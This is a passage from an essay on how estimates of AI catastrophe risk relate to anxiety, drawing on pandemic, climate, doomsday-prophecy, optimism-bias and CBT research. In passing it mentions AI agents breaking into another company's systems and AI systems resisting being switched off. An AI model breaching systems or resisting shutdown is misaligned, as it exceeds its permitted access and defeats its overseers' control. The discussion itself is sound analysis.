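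Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who gets which message. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a randomized trial of a short "selfie" video that sensibly treated hope and anxiety as separate outcomes, since people can become more hopeful without becoming less anxious. The paper argues that climate anxiety can be useful when people also have hope and ways of coping, though intense anxiety sometimes leaves them unable to act. To isolate the effect of a change in belief, an experiment would also have to record how likely participants thought a climate disaster was, as Johanna's experiment did for AI. Without that measure, researchers couldn't rule out that a hopeful video might cheer people up just by showing them others who care.

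### The pandemic

The Understanding America Study regularly surveys a panel of several thousand US adults. From March 2020, the surveys included questions about COVID-19. *Predictors of mental health during the Covid-19 pandemic in the US* explains that participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to catch the virus in the next three months and how likely they would be to die if they did. Multiplying the two answers gives a person's credence that they will catch the virus in that period and die of it. For example, answers of 20% and 5% give a credence of 1%. This measure is much closer to a p(doom) than a rating of worry is.

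In *Explaining the rise and fall of psychological distress during the COVID-19 crisis*, Robinson and Daly (2021) used the panel to study why distress rose so quickly that spring and then fell. They looked at changes in perceived risk, money worries, daily habits, employment, substance use and discrimination related to the virus. According to a summary by the University of Washington (2020), these changes together accounted for 70% of the rise in distress between mid-March and early April, and 46% of the fall between then and early June. Changes in perceived health risk explained more than any other factor.

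This is better evidence than the nuclear and climate surveys provide. It connects changes in people's estimates with changes in their distress, so a lifelong tendency to worry can't by itself explain the result. It also covers changes in both directions, whereas almost all the experiments on AI gave people alarming news.

This still doesn't prove that people's risk estimates changed before their distress did. Panel members reported both in the same surveys, so someone might have become anxious after losing a job and then begun to see the virus as more dangerous. Infections, deaths, school closures and frightening news also arrived together, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects.

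The measured changes accounted for 70% of the rise in average distress but only 46% of the fall. Some of the remaining improvement may have come from people getting used to a danger they thought was as great as before. It could also reflect things the researchers didn't measure, such as warmer weather.

*Psychological distress and adaptation to the COVID-19 crisis in the United States* (Daly and Robinson, 2021) found that distress had returned to its mid-March level by June, including among people with existing mental health conditions. By then the virus had killed more than 100,000 Americans. But mid-March was already a stressful time, so distress at that point may have been higher than usual for some people.

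*Perceived efficacy of COVID-19 restrictions, reactions and their impact on mental health*, a survey of six countries early in the outbreak, seems to contradict Robinson and Daly. People who thought they were more likely to catch the virus were not significantly more distressed. Distress was higher among younger people, those who thought the outbreak was less controllable, and those who felt more worried or scared. But if perceived risk distresses people by making them worry, a statistical model that already includes worry can make the risk look irrelevant. Many respondents also mentioned money and their relatives, and someone who feels safe may still fear for an elderly mother.

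Vaccines then gave people who trusted them a reason to worry less. *Network Analysis of Well-Being Dimensions in Vaccinated and Unvaccinated Samples* cites a study of 8,090 US adults in which vaccinated people came to see infection, hospitalization and death as less likely and became less distressed. In *Vaccination against COVID-19 reduces virus-related fears*, Seddig, Maskileyson and Davidov (2022) surveyed the same group of Germans in April and late summer 2021. Fear of the virus fell in general, and they concluded that vaccination had reduced it further.

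The effect on general distress may be small. *COVID-19 Vaccination Is Not Associated with Psychiatric Adverse Events* combined two studies with about 16,000 participants and found a difference of only 0.04 on a short measure of depression and anxiety, which hardly anyone would notice. People may become much less afraid of a particular danger but feel only slightly better overall. Vaccination also let people see friends again, so the small improvement may not have come entirely from believing they were safer.

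People seem to have taken less comfort from others' vaccination than from their own. In a survey of about two million US adults that *Network Analysis* also cites, vaccinated people had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, but unvaccinated people were no better off in places where more of their neighbors were vaccinated. No one can get individual protection from an AI catastrophe, so any good news would have to be about everyone's safety.

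### People who were certain of the date

Some prophecies of the end of the world include a date, so believers can find out they were wrong. People who fear AI may react like these believers, but this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because people can be worried or calm about both false prophecies and accurate warnings.

Researchers can study how losing a belief affects people only if those people really held it. In May 2012, an Ipsos poll found that one person in seven around the world thought the end of the world was near, and 8% named December 2012, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The essay concludes that they didn't really believe the prediction, and suggests that some people enjoy such predictions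 more than they fear them.

Harold Camping, an elderly Christian broadcaster in California, told his followers that God would take the saved to heaven on May 21, 2011. Everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world on October 21. He calculated the May date from the Bible, partly by counting 7,000 years from Noah's flood.

In the two weeks before May 21, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered 23 of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and larger sums, up to $500, four weeks later. Money would be useless by then if Camping was right. A person who doesn't mind taking risks should find the two offers equally good when

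5 = δ × *p* × *v*.

Here *v* is the later sum, *p* is the person's credence that the world will carry on, and δ (delta) is what a dollar received in a month is worth to them now. To estimate δ, the researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know the date. The median Adventist would wait for $7, so δ is 5/7, or about 0.71. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to any later sum on offer. If even $500 wasn't enough, *p* was at most 5 / (0.71 × 500), or 1.4%, so they were at least 98.6% sure that the world as they knew it would end.

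The sample was very small, and about half of the people the researchers approached declined after reading the consent form. But the choices were private, so the followers couldn't have been trying to impress each other. Several also said they had been spending their savings or making similar decisions.

The Adventists are in some ways a better comparison for people who fear AI. On average they put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40%, yet were willing to wait a month for two extra dollars. Their willingness to wait is consistent with sincere belief, because a 40% chance spread over 40 years is only about 0.1% a month, too little to affect the choice. Similarly, the engineer with a p(doom) of 50% can sincerely hold that estimate and still save for a house.

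### What became of the believers

Augenblick and colleagues couldn't contact the followers again after May 21, so they studied 1,538 posts from an online forum about the prophecy. In the days before May 21, members wrote about faith and hope and said goodbye to each other. A few hours after the end should have begun, some started to look for mistakes in the timing. The forum's moderator argued in a 6,600-word essay that the end would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator hadn't accounted for daylight saving time. The search for mistakes continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place after all.

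The researchers describe followers anxiously searching for an explanation that would preserve the prophecy's main ideas. But forum posts are a poor measure of wellbeing, because followers who felt relieved, or too ashamed to write, may have stopped posting.

The most famous account of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists joined her group under false pretenses. They reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, committed members held on to their beliefs and tried harder to convert others. Martin said that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so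 much light. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses the researchers' own notes to argue that this account is largely false. Martin and her followers had sought converts for months before December, so their later enthusiasm for the press was not new. The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and two dozen later books of her teachings contain no defense of the prophecy.

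The notes also suggest that Riecken helped produce the reaction the book describes. Martin believed Riecken had a special spiritual role. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, and she wept. He then returned and said his doubts were gone. Festinger wrote that she "brightened up fantastically", and she began writing the message about the canceled flood.

Kelly's evidence of interference is strong enough that the book can't be treated as a reliable record of how believers react. His case that belief died quickly is less complete. He accepts that some of it lasted for several days, and he found no record that Charles and Lillian Laughead, Martin's most important followers, ever formally took back their belief. Charles later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation than an admission of error.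 He, his wife and Martin all went on believing in messages from space, so they seem to have dropped the prediction but kept most of the worldview behind it.

Studies of other groups don't support the idea that failure makes believers recruit harder. Hardyck and Braden reported in 1962 that a group of Pentecostals kept their belief after a predicted disaster failed to come, but didn't try to convert others. Kelly also cites a study of a Baha'i group that shrank and lost conviction. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often religious movements survive a failed prophecy, because groups that survive are easier to find and study than those that disappear. Most of this research concerns membership and recruitment, and no one appears to have surveyed believers' mood or life satisfaction before and after the predicted date.

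The notes on Martin's group contain a few hints, such as one young follower's remark that the younger members felt let down because they had "wanted action and nothing happened". Although it was good news that North America didn't flood, these people had expected to be safe in a flying saucer, so they lost the rescue they were expecting. Most people who fear AI expect no rescue, so they should be more relieved if the danger passes. Someone who expects AI to bring either extinction or utopia might be an exception, because evidence that AI will change little would take away both prospects.

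Charles Laughead's university dismissed him for promoting the prophecy too aggressively, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter while others questioned his sanity. On the night the saucers failed to come, he told Riecken that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't risk doubting. Even if he stopped believing, he would still have to live with what he had done because of his belief, like the people who had made irreversible decisions before learning that they were unlikely to develop Huntington's disease.

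### What people think the end will be like

For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 Americans of different religions and none. About a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers also asked whether humans or a divine power would cause the end, how much influence people felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

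The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to answer questions about one kind of global risk, such as environmental disasters, nuclear war or technological dangers including AI. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports that people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, considered these risks more severe. Those who expected it soon were also more willing to support extreme measures such as martial law, while those who expected God to end the world were less willing. These patterns remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism and political conservatism.

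These results count against the idea that people who expect the end soon give up. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe by 2032 may be more determined to prevent it than a colleague who expects it in 2080. Someone who thinks AI progress can't be stopped might respond more like people who believe the end is up to God, though Billet and colleagues didn't test this.

People who viewed the end positively tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but the researchers were puzzled that they also gave more support to extreme measures. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet suggests that people who see a role for themselves in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. The survey measured how people viewed risks and what they would do about them, so it doesn't show whether such people are happier.

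*It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five earlier experiments on how people respond to a prediction that humanity will die out. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article making this prediction than people who didn't. Later experiments had participants think about symbolic immortality, meaning the ways people live on through their children, work or culture. This made those who believed in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence for the prediction. Extinction would end symbolic immortality, though they believed the soul would survive it.

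Beliefs about what would survive a catastrophe may matter for AI too. An increase in the estimated risk from 30% to 40% should be worse news for someone who thinks nothing would survive than for someone who, like the commenter who had grown calmer by 24, expects something of humanity to live on in machines.

### What is different about AI

Scientists agree that climate change is already happening and on what causes it, but experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from near zero to above 50%. This disagreement gives people who worry about AI some hope that the optimists are right, but it also keeps the question open. The disagreement can make them lonelier too. More than half of Hickman's young respondents were very worried about the climate, so most of them probably had friends who were worried too, while the content writer's friends and family thought her fear of AI was ridiculous.

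Evidence about AI changes almost as fast as evidence about the pandemic did, but it is harder to interpret. In 2020 people could follow daily counts of infections and deaths, and most people who caught the virus found that they survived it. No similar count exists for AI catastrophe. People can reasonably disagree about whether a new model that solves a famous mathematical problem is alarming or irrelevant.

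Most predictions about AI also have no date on which they fail. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Even if everyone is alive in 2031, that will still be true as a description of the risk in 2026. Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. If he meant something close to 10%, he thought survival was about nine times as likely as catastrophe, so a safe decade would do little to prove him wrong, and he could reasonably give the same figure for the next one. Camping's followers had been almost certain about a single day, so they did not have this justification for choosing another.

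Years without a catastrophe should still lower a person's estimate of the risk, but only slowly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe and that, if it does, it is equally likely to happen in any of the next 50 years. Ten safe years would rule out a fifth of the scenarios in which a catastrophe happens, leaving odds of 40 to 50, or a 44% chance. AI will also have become more capable during those ten years, which could raise the estimate again. Someone who waits for the danger to pass before relaxing may wait for most of their life.

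## How feelings shape the estimate

Someone who is tired of waiting for the danger to pass can also feel better by deciding that it was never serious. The video maker who became frightened in the summer of 2026 had earlier put p(doom) at 5% to 15%, partly because they could tolerate that view. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favor a conclusion one wants for other reasons. Feelings can raise an estimate as well as lower it, so any link between p(doom) and distress may exist partly because mood affects belief.

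### Taking up good news more than bad

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 again.

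In the paper's example, someone who puts their chance of cancer at 40% and learns that the average is 30% lowers their estimate to 31%. Someone who starts at 10% and sees the same average goes up only to 14%. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. The size of the surprise also predicted the size of the change about twice as strongly when the news was good (coefficients of 0.72 and 0.33). Participants remembered both kinds of figures equally well, so worse memory for the bad ones doesn't explain the difference.

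If people treated news about AI this way, balanced news would make them too optimistic. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and moves 70% of the way toward any lower figure she hears but only 30% of the way toward any higher one. If she hears one expert say 10% and then another say 30%, she ends at about 18%. If she hears them in the opposite order, she ends at about 14%. A reader who always moved halfway would end at 22.5% or 17.5% in the same two cases, which average out to the 20% she started with.

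### Whether the bias is real

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the asymmetry is a statistical artifact that even perfectly rational people would show. They told Neuroskeptic (2016), in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, that this is because people often have good reason to think their own risk differs from the average. A family history of heart attacks, for example, multiplies a person's risk by about 1.6.

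Suppose a man with that history thinks the average risk is 40%, so he puts his own at 64%. When he learns that the average is 30%, he should lower his estimate by 16 points, to 48%. A woman whose habits halve her risk thinks the average is 20%, so she puts her own at 10%. When she learns that it is 30%, she should raise her estimate by 5 points, to 15%. Both were wrong about the average by 10 points and neither is biased, but he moved about three times as far on good news as she did on bad news. The difference remains after allowing for how far each started from the 30% on the screen, since he closed 47% of that gap and she closed 25%.

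With a desirable event, such as winning a prize, the same arithmetic would make rational people look pessimistic, and Shah and colleagues reported this pattern too. They found no evidence of optimistic updating across five experiments.

Researchers who think the bias is real have responded to the critics, but the dispute remains open. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, called the critics' methods flawed and reported that people also favor good news about desirable events. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compared how much 27 people changed their beliefs with how much Bayes' rule required. They made larger changes after good news, although the rule required larger ones after bad news. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) found no asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad, where an artifact should have produced one. On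 the critics' side, *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that people generally change their minds less than they should, and that more of them lean towards pessimism than optimism.

Optimistic update bias may matter less for AI than it first appears, because all these experiments asked people about their own lives. When Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked about risks to the population, people's prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry. Extinction is also a risk to the population, and nobody can be safer from it than average.

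Climate change is a closer comparison. Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, gave 109 Germans 20 scenarios of climate damage and then showed them scientific projections. About 43% revised their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, and 48% did the opposite, so there was no general lean towards optimism. An average near zero can still hide people who are too easily reassured or too easily alarmed. In a larger study, people who favored good news reported doing less for the environment four weeks later. The effect was small, but it held after accounting for their earlier behavior.

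### When a little optimism pays

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker asked in 2005 which beliefs would serve a person best if comfort counted as well as accuracy. In their model, called optimal expectations, people enjoy or dread the future they expect and act on their beliefs, but their outcomes depend on the real probabilities. Slightly optimistic beliefs leave them better off than accurate ones, because a little optimism brings comfort straight away, and a decision that is slightly off the best one is almost as good.

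Suppose the evidence supports a p(doom) of 20%, and a person gains one unit of comfort for each percentage point she lowers her estimate below that. Acting on the wrong estimate harms her by 0.1 units times the square of the error in points. Lowering her estimate by 1 point brings 1 unit of comfort and 0.1 units of harm. Lowering it by 5 brings 5 units of comfort and 2.5 of harm, which is the best net result she can get. Lowering it by 10 brings 10 units of each, so she is no better off than if she had believed the 20% figure. If she persuades herself that the risk is zero, the harm is 40 units, twice the comfort she gains.

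How much a mistaken estimate of p(doom) harms a person depends on how much it changes what she does. If none of her decisions depend on p(doom), a mistake does her no harm and, under the model, she is best off with the most comfortable belief available. For an AI executive, most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, so the belief that suits the executive best could be far too optimistic for everyone else.

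People don't literally choose their beliefs, and the model fits some people badly. The content writer thought she could do nothing about AI, so optimism would have had very little downside for her, but she couldn't persuade herself to be optimistic. The model also assumes that a lower estimate is always more comforting.

### Denial, and what Bengio said about himself

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that many people dismiss the danger because accepting it would hurt. It compares the public's reaction to behavior in disasters, when many people carry on as normal. Survivors of the September 11 attacks waited an average of six minutes before starting to leave the towers, and around 1,000 people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. People who hear scientists warn about AI may likewise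 look for an explanation that lets them carry on as normal, such as that AI companies are hyping their products or that people who worry belong to a cult. PauseAI thinks these explanations appeal mainly because they are comforting.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, took years to accept warnings about it. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he said it was very hard for his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. He added, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". Bengio was describing his earlier motives after changing his mind, and people remember old motives as imperfectly as they remember old moods. But the admission was embarrassing for a famous scientist, which makes it more believable.

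His case doesn't show that others who doubt the danger have the same motive. PauseAI says it's no surprise that some of the fiercest deniers are AI researchers, since they have the most to lose by admitting that their work is dangerous. But they also know a lot about AI, which could equally explain why some of them are unconvinced. PauseAI is more persuasive when it answers the hype theory with claims that readers can check without guessing at anyone's motives. It points out that many of the scientists giving warnings had nothing to gain, and that the companies said almost nothing about the risk until May 2023.

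### Fear can raise the estimate

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky reported that people who had just read a news story about a tragedy gave higher estimates of how common many different misfortunes were. The increase was no greater for misfortunes that resembled the one in the story. A story about a happy event lowered estimates for a similarly broad range of misfortunes. But not all unpleasant feelings raise estimates of risk. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people judged risks pessimistically, while angry people judged them optimistically. Someone furious with AI companies may therefore be less inclined to overestimate the danger than someone who is terrified.

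Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, later tested how frightened people treat evidence by giving 35 people a version of the misfortunes task. They told 19 of them that they would afterwards have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on video and in front of judges. The other 16 expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. The calm group changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad. The threatened group showed no such difference, because they responded more to bad news than the calm group did and about the same to good news. People whose anxiety rose most responded most to bad news. The researchers found a similar link with anxiety among 28 firefighters in Colorado who did the task on duty.

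The speech had nothing to do with burglary or card fraud, so worry about one thing changed how people treated evidence about another. A researcher whose grant is about to run out might find an alarming paper more convincing than she would after a new grant came through. Her worry wouldn't necessarily make her wrong, though. The threatened group in this experiment weighed good and bad news more evenly, so if the bias towards good news is real, a little fear may correct it.

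But fear may also lead people to unwelcome conclusions too quickly. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021), participants judged whether they were seeing more phones or more televisions, and one of the answers was bad news for them. Those expecting a stressful social event needed weaker evidence than the others to settle on the bad answer, but equally strong evidence to settle on the good one. All these effects appeared while a threat or a story was fresh, so they don't show what months of anxiety would do to someone's p(doom).

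If fear raises estimates of p(doom) and higher estimates cause fear, the two could reinforce each other. Suppose every 10-point rise frightens someone enough to add 3 more points. A paper that justifies a 10-point rise would then raise their estimate by 10 + 3 + 0.9 and so on, or about 14 points in all. The process stops because each rise is smaller than the last. If each were just as large, the estimate would climb towards certainty with no new evidence. A reassuring paper would set off the same process in the other direction, so people in this loop would change their estimates more than the evidence warrants.

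### What a high estimate can offer

A high p(doom) can also be rewarding, because it can bring the special knowledge, meaning and community that Spencer Greenberg described. In his profile on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, Valentine writes that in 2020 he realized he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". He had spent about a decade trying to save the world and had helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills.

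Wanting to belong can also keep an estimate low. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that admitting worry had been almost dangerous for one's career. A person's p(doom) may therefore depend partly on where they work and who their friends are, and changing jobs could shift it without any new argument.

### Valentine's case for stepping back

In June 2025 Valentine turned his own experience into an argument about the community around LessWrong. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) can be set out in five steps:

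1. People have repeatedly believed that the end was near and been wrong. His parents, for example, had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s.
2. Some of them were expressing pain that came from somewhere else. His father blamed a fear of death that people couldn't face. Valentine suggests distress from infancy, before they could speak, which makes the whole world look terrible to them as adults.
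3. When such people meet, they confirm one another's fears, and ideas spread among them partly because they are frightening.
4. They can't discover this by checking their arguments, because the arguments would seem convincing to them either way.
5. They should therefore agree in advance on a time to reconsider. If January 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025, dire and always getting worse, they should consider whether emotional work is more urgent than planning for AI.

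He didn't claim the danger was imaginary, and he said he might be wrong about the community. He also thought that two decades of trying to scare people into action had worn them out, and that they needed a shared picture of a good future to work towards.

Many commenters objected to the date. One said that about 80% of the predictions on record didn't include disaster by 2028, so a quiet 2028 wouldn't count against them. Valentine admitted that he hadn't known this. Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would suggest that powerful AI is further off, but would reveal little about how dangerous it will be. The situation Valentine described may not arise anyway. Since he wrote, AI agents have broken into another company's systems and the heads of rival AI companies have agreed that development should slow down, so people have new reasons for alarm that don't depend on the mood of one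 forum.

The claim about infancy is the weakest step. One commenter, who considered himself gloomier and more traumatized than most people on the forum, expected powerful AI to arrive much later than most of them did. Another found it implausible that so many accomplished researchers had a childhood trauma that clouded their judgement of AI but not of other subjects. Valentine replied to one critic that he didn't care much about trauma in particular, and that his point depended on a drive to fixate on doom whether or not it is true. Commenters suggested other sources for such a drive, though nobody in the discussion had measured the effect of these or of trauma. One thought that people who feel cut off from the wider world enjoy worrying together. Another thought that believing in the apocalypse gives people an excuse to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes.

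The step about arguments is harder to dismiss, since people who share a fear might well overlook flaws in their reasoning. But as one commenter answered, this makes their arguments useless only if the distortion is overwhelming. If it is merely strong, good evidence should still affect what they conclude, especially evidence from outside the group. He mentioned the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which many experts had signed, and experiments in which AI systems had misbehaved. Valentine replied, correctly, that this didn't show how much of the alarm was exaggerated. But an unknown amount of exaggeration is a much smaller problem than arguments that carry no information.

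One commenter's history also counts against the idea that emotion alone shaped his forecast. In the mid-2000s he expected superintelligence between about 2035 and 2045. By 2018 he had moved away from that view because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and he returned to it when such systems appeared. Someone who needed to believe in doom would have had little reason to abandon the forecast for several years.

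Commenters also proposed tests that could be run before 2028. One suggested comparing what people talk about with what would help. Guessing the date of a catastrophe is more exciting than studying how AI systems work internally, which is useful, so a community that spends too much time on dates may be following its feelings. He guessed that most people involved were doing this. But people also want to know the date so they can make decisions about pensions and children, which makes the result hard to interpret.

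A better proposal was to measure people's mood as they become convinced of the danger or stop believing in it. Researchers could also test whether people who take up exercise or meditation feel better and then become less convinced. If they became less convinced without meeting any new arguments, that would be direct evidence that their mood had been keeping their p(doom) high. A randomized version would be stronger, because people who choose to meditate may already be changing in other ways. Valentine liked the idea, but nobody appears to have carried it out.

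### When the cause of a belief counts against it

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on the same forum, goes further than Valentine did. It links extreme fear of AI to paranoia, obsessive thoughts and a need for control, and suggests that the greatest danger may be people's tendency to expect catastrophe. It says much less about whether AI could escape human control, which it treats as speculation. A commenter who was not an AI doomer replied that civilizations such as Rome have collapsed, and that AI could cause great suffering just by disrupting politics and trade.

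The writer C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for this kind of reasoning, in which someone assumes that a person is wrong and then explains how they came to be wrong. Philosophers call the broader mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. A tenant may think he smells gas every week because he is anxious, but there may still be a leak one week.

Worried people can say that optimists are protecting their careers or their peace of mind, and optimists can say that worried people are projecting their own pain or enjoying the company of others who worry. Someone who rejected every estimate that might have an emotional cause would have to reject both a 1% and a 50% chance of catastrophe, and still wouldn't know what to believe.

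The cause of a belief matters when people rely on each other's opinions. Suppose someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% hears that an expert is alarmed. She thinks he would have an 80% chance of being alarmed if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, so she doubles her odds, which raises her estimate to 18%. Then she learns that he is alarmed by most things, and changes those figures to 90% and 80%. With the new figures, his alarm should raise her estimate from 10% to only about 11%. If he would have been alarmed whatever the evidence, she should return to 10%, but his temperament gives her no reason to go lower. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from an executive who would be calm whatever the evidence.

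If he gives her a reason to think that AI systems will resist being switched off, however, she can examine it herself, and his mood does not make it any stronger or weaker. A psychological explanation should therefore have the most effect on people who have never looked at the arguments and trust someone who has.

People can ask the same question about their own beliefs. An emotional cause undermines an estimate to the extent that the person would have held it regardless of the evidence. The video maker had wanted a tolerable view, which is a reason to distrust their old estimate of 5% to 15%. But they raised it after the incident in 2026, so their wish for comfort evidently did not stop them from responding to evidence, though it may have delayed the change.

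### Checking one's own estimate

A written record makes it easier to notice when mood is moving an estimate. Once a month, someone could write down their p(doom), the outcome and time span it covers, and their main reasons for it, and only then note how they feel. Writing the reasons first leaves less room to invent them to suit the mood. Suppose a person writes 20% in May and 35% in June, with the same reasons both times, and also notes in June that she has slept badly for two weeks. To justify that increase, she would need new evidence that is about twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If she can't say what that evidence was, the bad sleep may well explain the increase.

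It also helps to write down beforehand what would change the estimate, and in which direction. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said he would be more optimistic if AI progress needed even more computing power than the trend suggested, or if algorithms improved more slowly despite the wide use of AI for programming. Another had stored specific predictions somewhere safe to keep himself honest. Someone who can name developments that would raise their p(doom) but none that would lower it is violating conservation of expected evidence.

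People can also ask whether they felt relieved before they had checked the argument. A worried reader who feels better after reading the headline of a reassuring paper has responded only to its conclusion, though the paper may still be right. She can test her reaction by asking what faults she would have looked for if the same method had produced an alarming result. Richard Smith felt hopeful again before he read the researchers who comforted him, so he had particular reason to read them critically. Sudden dread calls for the same care, since people can also believe an alarming paper before they reach its evidence.

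Knowing about these biases is probably not enough. Kube and colleagues showed some participants a video about misjudging risk, then part of a talk by Tali Sharot on the optimism bias. This did not significantly change how they took in climate news. Nobody appears to have tested whether written records work better for AI risk. They could make matters worse for someone who already checks compulsively, because a regularly revised estimate would be another number to worry about.

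## Relief with and without a change of estimate

Someone can estimate their p(doom) as honestly as possible and still feel terrible about it. A good argument that the danger is smaller might help them, and so might learning to live with their current estimate. Psychologists have tested both approaches in clinical trials, but almost always on people with other fears.

### Weighing the evidence for a fear

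Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), one of the most widely used treatments for anxiety, often has people examine whether a frightening thought is true. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg gave the example of someone who starts to think a friend no longer likes them because the friend hasn't texted back. The person goes through the evidence for and against this, and often feels better afterwards.

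CBT seems to make people's judgements of danger more realistic. *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders improve threat reappraisal?* (2021) combined 19 randomized trials with 1,594 participants. The judgements of people who had CBT improved by 1.08 standard deviations more than those of people on waiting lists, a large difference, but by only 0.29 more than those of people in active control groups. The benefit was greatest for panic disorder (1.06) and smallest for generalized anxiety disorder (0.35), perhaps because someone who fears that a racing heart will kill them can find out within minutes that it won't, whereas general worries often concern things months or years away.

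It is harder to show that people recover because they come to see less danger, since feeling calmer can also make a danger seem less likely. *Threat Reappraisal as a Mediator of Symptom Change in Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment* reviews 25 studies of the question. In 13, the statistics were consistent with lower estimates of danger explaining the recovery. Only 7 tested whether the lower estimates caused anxiety to fall, and 6 of those found that they did.

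In *Mediators in Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety*, Hedman, Andersson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 81 people with severe health anxiety to 12 weeks of online CBT or to a waiting list with a discussion forum. They questioned participants every week to see which changes came first. When people came to see disease as less likely, their health anxiety tended to be lower the following week. The same was true when they paid less attention to their bodies or tolerated uncertainty better. But the questions about risk and anxiety came from the same questionnaire, so they may partly have measured the same thing.

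This treatment also involved little argument about the odds. One of its 12 modules dealt with anxious thinking, while seven had people face what frightened them without checking their bodies or asking for reassurance. People can evidently come to see a danger as less likely without hearing a new argument about it. *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders* describes another reason to doubt that therapists need to challenge thoughts, which is that many patients improve early in CBT, before they have had time to learn how to challenge their thoughts.

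### Worries that people can check

In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), LaFreniere and Newman had 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder write down their worries when prompted for 10 days. Participants reviewed their worries online each night and tracked the outcomes over 30 days. They found that 91.4% of their predictions did not come true, and the most common result for an individual was that none did. Participants had also greatly overestimated how likely their worries were to come true.

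Those with the highest share of untrue worries improved the most. This supports the idea that seeing their predictions fail helped them, but people whose worries came true probably had a worse month, which could also explain why they improved less.

The method needs an outcome that people can recognize. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes a similar form on which clients write how a film director would stage the outcome they fear. Once the event has passed, they record whether it went better or worse than expected. Someone who dreads being late for work can do this the next morning. A client who dreads an AI catastrophe could describe the scene in detail but might have to leave the outcome blank for 40 years. Anyone still able to fill in the form would also report that no catastrophe had happened, whether the risk had been 1% or 50%.

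Telling this client that most worries don't come true doesn't help either. About one in 12 worries came true in LaFreniere and Newman's study, so someone with a p(doom) of 5% already thinks their fear is less likely to come true than the average worry there. The participants expected bad outcomes much more often than they occurred, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes that could show the same mistake in a p(doom).

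People who fear AI can test some of their worries. They may expect that the next alarming report will leave them unable to work for days, or that their friends will laugh if they bring up the subject. If they read the report and are back at work the same day, they have learned that they cope better than they expected, but they have learned nothing about AI.

### When a reassuring argument helps

Greenberg thinks that "consider the evidence" is unhelpful advice for people who work on existential risk, because they have usually considered it at length and concluded that the danger is serious. A friend or therapist who suggests this may only show them that he hasn't understood why they are afraid.

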